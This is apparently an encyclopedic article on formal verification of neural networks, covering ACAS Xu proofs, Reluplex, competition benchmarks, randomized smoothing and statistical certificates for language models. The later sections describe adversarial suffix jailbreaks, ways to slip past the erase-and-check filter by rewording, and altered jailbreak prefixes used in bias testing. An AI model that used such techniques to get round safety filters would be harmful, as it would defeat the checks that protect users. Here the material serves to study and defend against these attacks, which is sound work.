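# Formal verification of neural networks, and whether guarantees for simple properties should come first

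## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. Engineers developed it for hardware circuits and conventional software. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers, language models and some experimental aircraft controllers. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote.

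Some researchers hope that such proofs will one day cover alignment, meaning that an advanced AI system acts as people intend across the open-ended situations it may meet. Some people think researchers should first prove simpler properties of existing models, because a method should be shown to work on a small, fully stated claim before anyone relies on it for a large, vague one. Others doubt that this would lead to proofs of alignment, because the harms people fear from advanced AI depend on the world around the model, which an inequality between two outputs can't describe.

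### A network as a function

A proof treats a network as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. A photograph enters as the brightness values of its pixels, and a sentence as numbers that stand for pieces of text. These numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Verification research has worked mostly with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. In matrix notation, a layer computes ReLU(Ax + b), where x holds the inputs, A the weights and b the biases. A network is a chain of such layers, though the last one often leaves out the ReLU.

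*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output adds the first two values and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always equals x₂, the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This algebra is already a proof that covers every pair of real numbers.

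Bollig also presents a second network with the same shape but untidy weights. Its hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂), and its output is 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the maximum function, but three trials are weak evidence for that.

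### Proof and test

Settling the matter requires a property, which is a statement about the network that is either true or false, such as "The output lies within 0.5 of the larger input." A property becomes a specification once it is precise enough for a program or a proof to check, which includes naming the exact set of inputs it covers, called the declared domain. Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 100. The three trials above satisfy the property, but for the inputs 100 and 0 the network returns 107.9, which is off by 7.9. An input that violates the property is called a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to make the property false.

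The property becomes true when both inputs are limited to between 0 and 5. On these inputs the total in h₁ never falls below zero, so its ReLU changes nothing. The total in h₂ is positive when 1.13x₂ exceeds 0.1x₁, and the total in h₃ is positive when x₁ exceeds x₂. These two conditions divide the square of possible inputs into three regions, and within each region the network reduces to a linear formula (1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07, for instance, where x₁ is much larger than x₂). The error is also linear within each region, so it reaches its extremes at the corners, and checking those few points proves the property for all the infinitely many inputs in the square. The largest error is at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0, where the network returns 5.46.

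A bicycle lock with four dials shows the difference between testing and proving. Suppose the owner wants to know that none of the other 9,999 combinations opens it. Trying two hundred of them is a test, and a faulty lock could easily pass. Trying all of them is a proof. Opening the case and seeing that the bolt cannot move until four notches line up is also a proof, and the same reasoning would work for a lock with forty dials, which has too many combinations to try. Software tests have the same limit as the two hundred tries. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that they cover finitely many inputs, and that a program that passes every test may still fail on an unseen input.

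In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write the usual verification problem as "for every x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P defines the declared domain and Q is the condition the output must satisfy. A counterexample is an x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q. A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample or shows that none exists. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a verifier's possible verdicts "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

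A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed by replacing the network's exact set of possible outputs with a simpler set that contains it. If this larger set lies within the safe region, the property holds. If part of it falls outside, the verifier may be unable to tell whether the network can produce a bad output or whether the unsafe part comes only from the simplification.

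### The gaps around a proof

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes four levels that formal methods have to connect (properties, specification, implementation and reality) and sees a substantial difficulty in each step between them. For neural networks, it helps to split the implementation in two, which gives five levels: what people want, the specification, the network as mathematics, the network as it runs on hardware, and the world. A proof covers only the step between the specification and the network as mathematics.

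A standard benchmark property for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. That is how Cordeiro and colleagues describe it in words. The Stony Brook AI Institute's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021) gives the formula, which restricts the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 and the bearing to within 0.06 of dead ahead, and sets lower limits on the relative heading and both speeds. An intruder at a distance of 1,400 can fit the description in words but falls outside the formula, so a proof of the formula does not cover it.

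Writing the formula more carefully would narrow this gap, but it would not make it possible to prove that the formula matches what its author wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) makes the general point that verification shows a program satisfies its specification, but not whether the specification captures what its author meant. Their tool for catching mismatches uses one language model to translate a formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second to judge whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. This check is sensible, but it relies on a model's judgement.

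Even a written specification has not always had a clear meaning. Most verifiers accept queries in a common language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the language had no formal syntax or semantics and no way to state which type of number a query was about, and that tool builders implemented incompatible variants. The second version is meant to fix these problems.

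Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, while chips compute with rounded ones, and the verifier is often run on a converted copy of the network instead of the original file. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat the theoretical network and the deployed one as different mathematical objects, so a proof about the first need not hold for the second.

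Finally, a proof about software does not by itself guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recounts that the guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not the descent or a defective transistor in the computer that ran the code. Neural networks add another difficulty, because usually nobody can mathematically define the inputs a network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common workaround, which is to approximate those inputs by small regions around the training examples. How much of real use those regions cover is a separate empirical question.

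### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

A network can be called "verified" despite any of these gaps. Readers can find the gaps by asking five questions, whether the guarantee concerns an aircraft controller or a language model.

1. *Which object did the proof cover, the deployed network or an altered one?* Researchers sometimes replace components that are hard to reason about, or prove a result about a simplified copy. The result may still be valuable, but it belongs to the object that went into the proof.
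2. *What property?* The answer is the formula. An English summary of it may promise more, as the ACAS Xu example shows.
3. *On which inputs?* A domain might be a whole range of sensor readings, a tiny region around one photograph or a list of prompts in a file.
4. *Is the argument deductive, statistical or heuristic?* A deductive argument allows no exceptions inside the domain. A statistical one uses random samples to bound how often the property fails, with some stated confidence. A heuristic one relies on an assumption that seems reasonable and that nobody has proved, for instance that two quantities inside the network vary independently.
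5. *Who or what checked it?* Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict of "holds" is harder to check, because the verifier is itself a large program built for speed. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a smaller program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou has a checker of this sort, although that checker uses floating-point arithmetic too. A separate checker, written in the language Imandra, computes exactly and runs more slowly.

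For the small network above, the object is the network with exactly the weights Bollig prints, the property is an error below 0.5, and the domain is all pairs of inputs between 0 and 5. The argument is deductive, and a reader can check it by hand.

### From simple to open-ended properties

How hard these questions are to answer depends heavily on the property. "Output A stays below output B" is among the easier ones. It is simple in the sense that it concerns an existing network and can be fully specified in terms of that network's inputs and outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved claims of roughly this type about prototype ACAS Xu networks, including that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. An engineer who thinks the formula doesn't capture the intended requirement can name the number in it that should change.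 Bollig shows that for ReLU networks, any specification built from linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers over real numbers is decidable, which means that some algorithm always reaches the right answer, though it may take far too long to be useful.

Much of what people want from even a modest classifier is hard to state formally. An animal classifier should recognize cats, for example, but it is extraordinarily difficult to specify which grids of pixels show a cat, and Bollig remarks that someone who could do it would probably not need the network. Local robustness can be specified. It means that no change below a given size to a given picture changes the network's decision. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes verification research as largely concentrated on a restricted class of properties, above all local robustness. This property is useful, but it doesn't guarantee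 that the decision is correct, because a network that labels a picture of a cat as a dog satisfies it if the label stays the same under every such change.

"The model closes quotation marks correctly" is moderately hard to specify. The sentence is easy to understand, but a specification has to cover apostrophes, nested quotations, and cases where the model might reasonably write another word before closing the quotation. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, avoids most of these complications by narrowing the claim. The domain is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and "correctly" means in agreement with a short reference program. The check compares only the model's scores for the single and double quotation marks, so a model passes if it scores the right mark above the wrong one, even if it would in fact have written some other word. Somani states explicitly that the result does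 not cover other prompts or the full vocabulary. A program can check the narrowed property because it only compares two outputs on a finite list, but the property leaves out much of what the English sentence means.

Nobody has shown how to narrow "the model never deceives its user" in the same way without losing its point. Whether "The shop is closed" is honest or a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it, so a specification can't identify deception from the output text alone. It would need to define what the model believes and what it is trying to bring about, in terms of something one can compute from the network or observe in its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why no such definition is available. To label an act as strategic deception, an observer has to reason about what the model would have done in other scenarios, which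 is why a stick insect is a poor example of strategic deception even though it is well adapted to create false beliefs in whoever looks at it. Language models also slip easily into playing a role. And when a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, the prompt may have induced a lie, or it may have changed what the model takes to be true, in which case the second answer is better described as honest.

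Whether a statement deceives depends on the facts and on what the listener comes to believe, so the specification would have to represent both, as well as the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of an authentic photograph that misleads because someone shows it out of context, and doubts that "misinformation" has a workable definition. The declared domain would be every conversation a user might start.

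A researcher could substitute another property for the missing specification, for example that the model never contradicts a fixed database of facts on a fixed list of questions. A verifier could at least attempt to prove this property, but a model could satisfy it and still mislead its users about everything the database leaves out.

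## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. It is well suited to formal verification because its networks are small, their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and an engineer can state in numbers what the advice should be in at least some situations.

### From a table to 45 networks

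ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table rather than a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They used this model to compute the table, which scores five advisories in every state. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft need not turn. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

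The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how engineers shrank it. Dropping states in regions where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, which still left 120 million states and more than 2 gigabytes. A modern computer can store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that would run on older equipment. They estimated that anything below 120 megabytes would do. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2% of states.

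However, running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table by previous advisory (five values) and by time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds), and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one network has to run for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

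The first set of 45 networks had about a quarter more near mid-air collisions in simulation than the table. After changes to the training, the networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, over 10 million simulated encounters. The networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

These results are good, but no number of simulated encounters can cover all the real-valued inputs between the table's entries. Julian et al. and Katz et al. therefore wanted proofs as well as simulation.

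### Ten properties as inequalities

Each network in the study by Katz and colleagues has five inputs: the distance to the intruder in feet (ρ), the angle to the intruder relative to the aircraft's heading (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's heading (ψ), and the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second (v_own and v_int). Angles are in radians and measured counterclockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The inputs pass through six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The five outputs are the scores of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

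Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Three of them show the range:

- Property 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. As a formula, if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score is at most 1,500.
- Property 5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right". The formula requires 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400.
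- Property 8: if vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The formula requires 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds between 600 and 1,200.

Like the head-on property, property 5 covers far fewer situations than its description in words suggests. It applies only when the intruder is between 11 and 23 degrees to the left and its heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite.

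### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex proves a property by showing that it has no counterexample. For property 1, it searches for an input in the stated range that gives "clear of conflict" a score above 1,500.

Most of this question consists of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method solves efficiently. It starts with initial values for the variables and repeatedly changes those that violate a constraint, until all the constraints are satisfied or it can show that no values satisfy them. The simplex method can't handle ReLUs directly, because max(0, z) is not linear. One could try both cases of every ReLU (positive total or not) and solve a linear problem for each combination, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of this work by treating the ReLUs as constraints that it can temporarily violate and repair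 later.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate Reluplex on a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y. Each hidden unit has two variables, b for its value before the ReLU and f for its value after. The linear constraints are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, and the ReLU constraints are f₁ = max(0, b₁) and f₂ = max(0, b₂). To check the claim that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1, Reluplex searches for an x in that range with y between 0.5 and 1.

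| Change | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Constraint still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

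The input 0.5 is a counterexample to the claim. After the third line, all the linear constraints hold but the first ReLU constraint does not. A single repair to b₁ was enough to trigger the remaining corrections, and Reluplex never had to split a ReLU into its two cases.

A proof shows that the constraints contradict each other. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 1.5 on the same inputs. Since x lies between 0 and 1, b₁ does too, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged and f₁ is at most 1. Since b₂ is never positive, f₂ is 0. Therefore y is at most 1, and no counterexample exists.

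In larger networks, bounds like these often leave a ReLU undecided, and repairing one ReLU can break another. When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases. In one case b is at least zero and f equals b, and in the other b is at most zero and f is 0. Each case has tighter bounds, which may settle other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which earlier split caused it, so it can undo several splits at once.

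This approach is not guaranteed to be fast, since Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. But it helped a great deal in a test of eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Ten days of computing in 2017, under six hours in 2026

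The ten properties were harder than those eight queries. Katz and colleagues specified for each property which networks it applies to, and obtained these results:

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 |
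| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No answer on 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted on 1 | 11 |
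| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10. Faraway intruder: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 6 |

That makes 130 proofs and 36 refutations in about ten days of computing, not counting the five attempts that ran out of time.

The researchers responded differently to the two refuted properties. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real inconsistency between the network and the table, which simulations had also shown, and they planned to retrain the network. After finding counterexamples to property 2, they dropped the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. A counterexample doesn't show whether the network is faulty or the property was badly chosen, so someone who understands aircraft has to examine it.

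Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 186 instances, each pairing one property with one network. The limit was 116 seconds per instance, so no tool could take more than six hours in total. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. These instances include the five on which Reluplex ran out of time. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, and some from newer methods based on bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's outputs from the limits on its inputs.

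The competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, which adds 15 instances that Katz and colleagues had left out. For example, they did not apply property 3 to the networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice when the other aircraft is well above or below. A refutation in one of the added instances is therefore a valid benchmark result, but it doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

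### From scores to safe flight

The proofs assume exact values for distance, angle and speed, but sensors are imprecise. In the system that Julian and colleagues describe, a filter turns the sensor data into several possible states with weights, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted total. A property that holds for each state can fail for this total. Suppose two states are equally likely, and lower scores are better. In one state, "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "weak right" score 1, 0 and 10. In the other, they score 1, 10 and 0. The strong turns score worse. "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either state, so property 3 holds. But the averages are 1, 5 and 5, so the system would advise "clear of conflict". The real networks may never produce such scores, but the proof of property 3 doesn't rule them out. The system also adjusts the scores before using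 them, for instance to avoid ending an alert too early, and the proofs cover only the unadjusted scores.

Each proof also covers only one advisory at one moment. In property 5, both aircraft may be flying at 400 feet per second in nearly opposite directions. An intruder 400 feet away then draws level in about half a second, during which a strong turn changes the other aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees. The aircraft pass within about 160 feet of each other even though the network gives the advice the property requires. Whether they get into that position depends on the advice in the preceding seconds. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the advisories avoids collisions.

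It is also doubtful whether the ten properties describe the intended behaviour. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested them on the original tables. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that gives exactly the table's advisory in every listed state. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed in some of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues conclude that what researchers verified on the networks differs from what the reference system does.

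This conclusion seems too strong for some of the properties. Properties 5 and 7 failed only in tables for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues never applied them to. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the diagrams store only the winning advisory, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested a different version of them. Their broader question is still a good one. If a property and the certified table disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and a proof about the network can't settle that.

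Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the small networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the table's advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is to turn. A mismatch isn't always dangerous, since it may only be a weak turn instead of a strong one, and the final networks that Julian and colleagues simulated had no more near-collisions than the table. But the ten properties constrain the networks so little that a network can satisfy all those proved for it and still differ from the table in many of the states where the advice matters most.

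The decision diagrams also weaken the original case for a network. All five take about 12 megabytes in total, well below the 120 that Julian and colleagues considered sufficient, and they reproduce the tables' advisories exactly. Their main drawback is that they discard the scores, which the system needs to weigh several intruders against each other.

### Including the aircraft's motion

A proof about collisions must combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move. This is difficult for ACAS Xu because each advisory changes the flight path and selects which of the 45 networks runs next, and the intruder may also turn.

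Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, cersyve, that handles motion in simpler control problems. It combines a controller, its equations of motion and a safety certificate into one large network. The certificate defines a set of states. The verifier must prove that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller's next step from any of those states stays in the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set remains safe at every later step, so the verifier doesn't have to examine whole trajectories. Three tools solved all twelve instances in 2026, proving six and refuting six. The tasks have two to six state variables.

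Such a proof applies to a real aircraft only to the extent that the equations of motion describe it accurately. Another benchmark, for a small drone that moves in two dimensions, replaces the equations with a neural network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics. A proof in that benchmark is about the approximation, so someone still has to show that it matches the real drone closely enough.

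### Evidence for certification

Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that neural networks had never been used in certified, safety-critical avionics, and suggested that Reluplex might help to certify them. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for assuring learned components.

Collins Aerospace also contributed a benchmark to the competition, an example of the kind of evidence a manufacturer might offer. Its networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties require the estimate to stay stable under small changes to the sensor readings, move in the right direction as readings change, and fall within an expected range for certain inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools solved all 62 instances, 17 of them by finding a counterexample.

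According to Collins Aerospace, checking a network's correctness and robustness is a crucial step in demonstrating that it has no unintended functionality. The claim that a network has no unintended functionality is much broader than any of the properties, because it covers everything the network might do. Proofs on selected ranges of inputs can support that claim, but they can't establish it without an argument that the selected ranges and properties are enough.

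### The five questions

Each ACAS Xu proof covers a single prototype network, without the filter before it, the score adjustments after it or the switching between networks. The property to be proved is one of ten formulas about the network's five scores, and it applies to inputs within given ranges of physical values. These ranges can be as narrow as the 150-foot band of distances in property 5 or span nearly every possible encounter, as in property 7.

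Katz and colleagues' argument is deductive. They proved that their algorithm is sound, but their program used rounded numbers. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its equations when the error grew too large. They say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

Three verifiers now agree on every instance of the benchmark, and the competition's organizers check each reported counterexample by running it through the network themselves. They don't yet require a certificate for a proof, so confidence that a property holds still depends on the verifiers and their agreement with each other.

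## Guarantees stated as probabilities

A verifier such as Reluplex has to reason about the units inside a network, which becomes impractical as networks grow. Another approach is to run the network many times and draw a statistical conclusion. This works for networks of any size and for models that outsiders can only query through a company's interface. The guarantee comes with a probability, and its strength depends on whether that probability is over noise, prompts or the model's replies.

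### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses sampling to guarantee local robustness. The method builds a second classifier g from any image classifier f. Given an image x, g returns the class that f would return most often for copies of x with random noise added to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

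If f answers "cat" for nearly all noisy copies of x, a small change to x can't change the majority answer, because most noisy copies of the changed image could also be noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues measure the size of a change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel value by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

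Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the majority class to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g's answer is the same for every image within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so R is about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst case among all classifiers that answer "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies of x. When x moves in a given direction, the classifier that loses its majority soonest has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with "cat" on the near side. For 99% of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. If x moves 0.5 towards the boundary, this classifier still answers "cat" for 91% of the noisy copies. The share falls to 50% only when x reaches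 the boundary. Every other classifier that meets the 99% condition does at least as well, so the guarantee holds even if we don't know how f works.

Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies limits this bound even when f gives all of them the same class. If the true probability is p, then n copies all get that class with probability pⁿ, which is below 0.001 whenever p is below 0.001^(1/n). The best possible lower bound is therefore 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5 it gives these radii:

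| Noisy copies, all given the same class | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A classifier that answered "cat" for every image would be robust at any distance, but testing it on 100,000 noisy copies of an image could certify it only to a distance of 1.91. A larger σ raises this limit, but the extra noise also hides more of the image.

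The 2019 results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show this trade-off. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 0.5, it was right on 57%, and both right and certified to a radius of 1 on 37%. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and both right and certified to a radius of 3 on 12%. The test used 500 images, and each certificate took 110 seconds. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images.

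The strongest later methods remove the noise before classifying the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, as state of the art for this step. Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, the denoiser and the classifier can together count as f, and the classifier can be one that was never trained on noisy images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses one with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. However, the denoiser's estimate of how much noise an image contains can be wrong. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle those errors and reports a new best certified accuracy on ImageNet. Denoising also adds computation, and *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports beating classical smoothing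 with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods use.

All these guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may still change its answer after a tiny change to the picture, so a company that certified g and deployed f would have no guarantee. A real system can only approximate g, because it must estimate the majority from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies and declined to answer on 12% of images, which fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it decline more often by finding a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the majority barely above half.

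At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 500 could contain an average of 0.5 wrong certificates. That risk is small for most purposes, but a deductive proof doesn't have it.

### Erasing what an attacker may have added

Euclidean distance makes little sense for text, and attackers of language models don't need to keep their changes small. They often add a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request to make the model comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack in which 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16%.

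Their defence, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the model to label prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the system rejects the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds 13 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would have flagged. Removing the last 13 tokens leaves the original request, so the filter flags that version. The same proof works for every possible addition of up to 20 tokens at the end.

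The system is therefore certain to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches when nobody has tampered with them. On harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, that share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples from the same collection. A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so they tested safe prompts separately. The system labelled 97% of those correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

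The certificate covers the filter's decision, but the language model behind it remains as easy to manipulate as before. The certificate also covers only added tokens, so an attacker who rewords the request produces a new prompt that the filter may miss. If attackers can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the system has to try every combination of tokens to erase, which takes about 2.4 million checks for a 50-token prompt with up to five additions.

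### Certificates of bias and knowledge

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has developed certificates for a language model's replies. The group defines a probability distribution over prompts and bounds how often the model gives an acceptable reply to prompts drawn from it. The group doesn't try to prove that a model never fails, because someone can usually find a prompt on which it does.

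Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this to nine models. They send a model two prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man's work and about a woman's work. They put a random prefix before both prompts, and a program judges whether the pair of replies shows bias. Some prefixes are random tokens. Others are made from a well-known jailbreak (a text written to get around a model's safety training) by adding instructions from other jailbreaks and randomly changing individual tokens. They test each pair of prompts with 50 random prefixes and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

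The table gives results for 250 pairs of prompts about gender and professions. The middle column shows how often replies were unbiased after the original jailbreak, and the last column shows the average lower and upper bounds for the randomly altered versions.

| Model | Original jailbreak | Altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
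| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

GPT-4's result is a good argument for this method. The model did almost perfectly on the fixed jailbreak, but sampling many variants revealed failures that the fixed test had missed.

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less reassuring than it looks. Even if all 50 samples are judged unbiased, the lower bound is only about 93%, so the certificate can't rule out bias in several percent of cases. Refusals also count as unbiased. The bias-detection program's labels for this dataset matched human judgments only 76% of the time, so the interval describes how often the program finds no bias, which may differ from how often the responses are unbiased.

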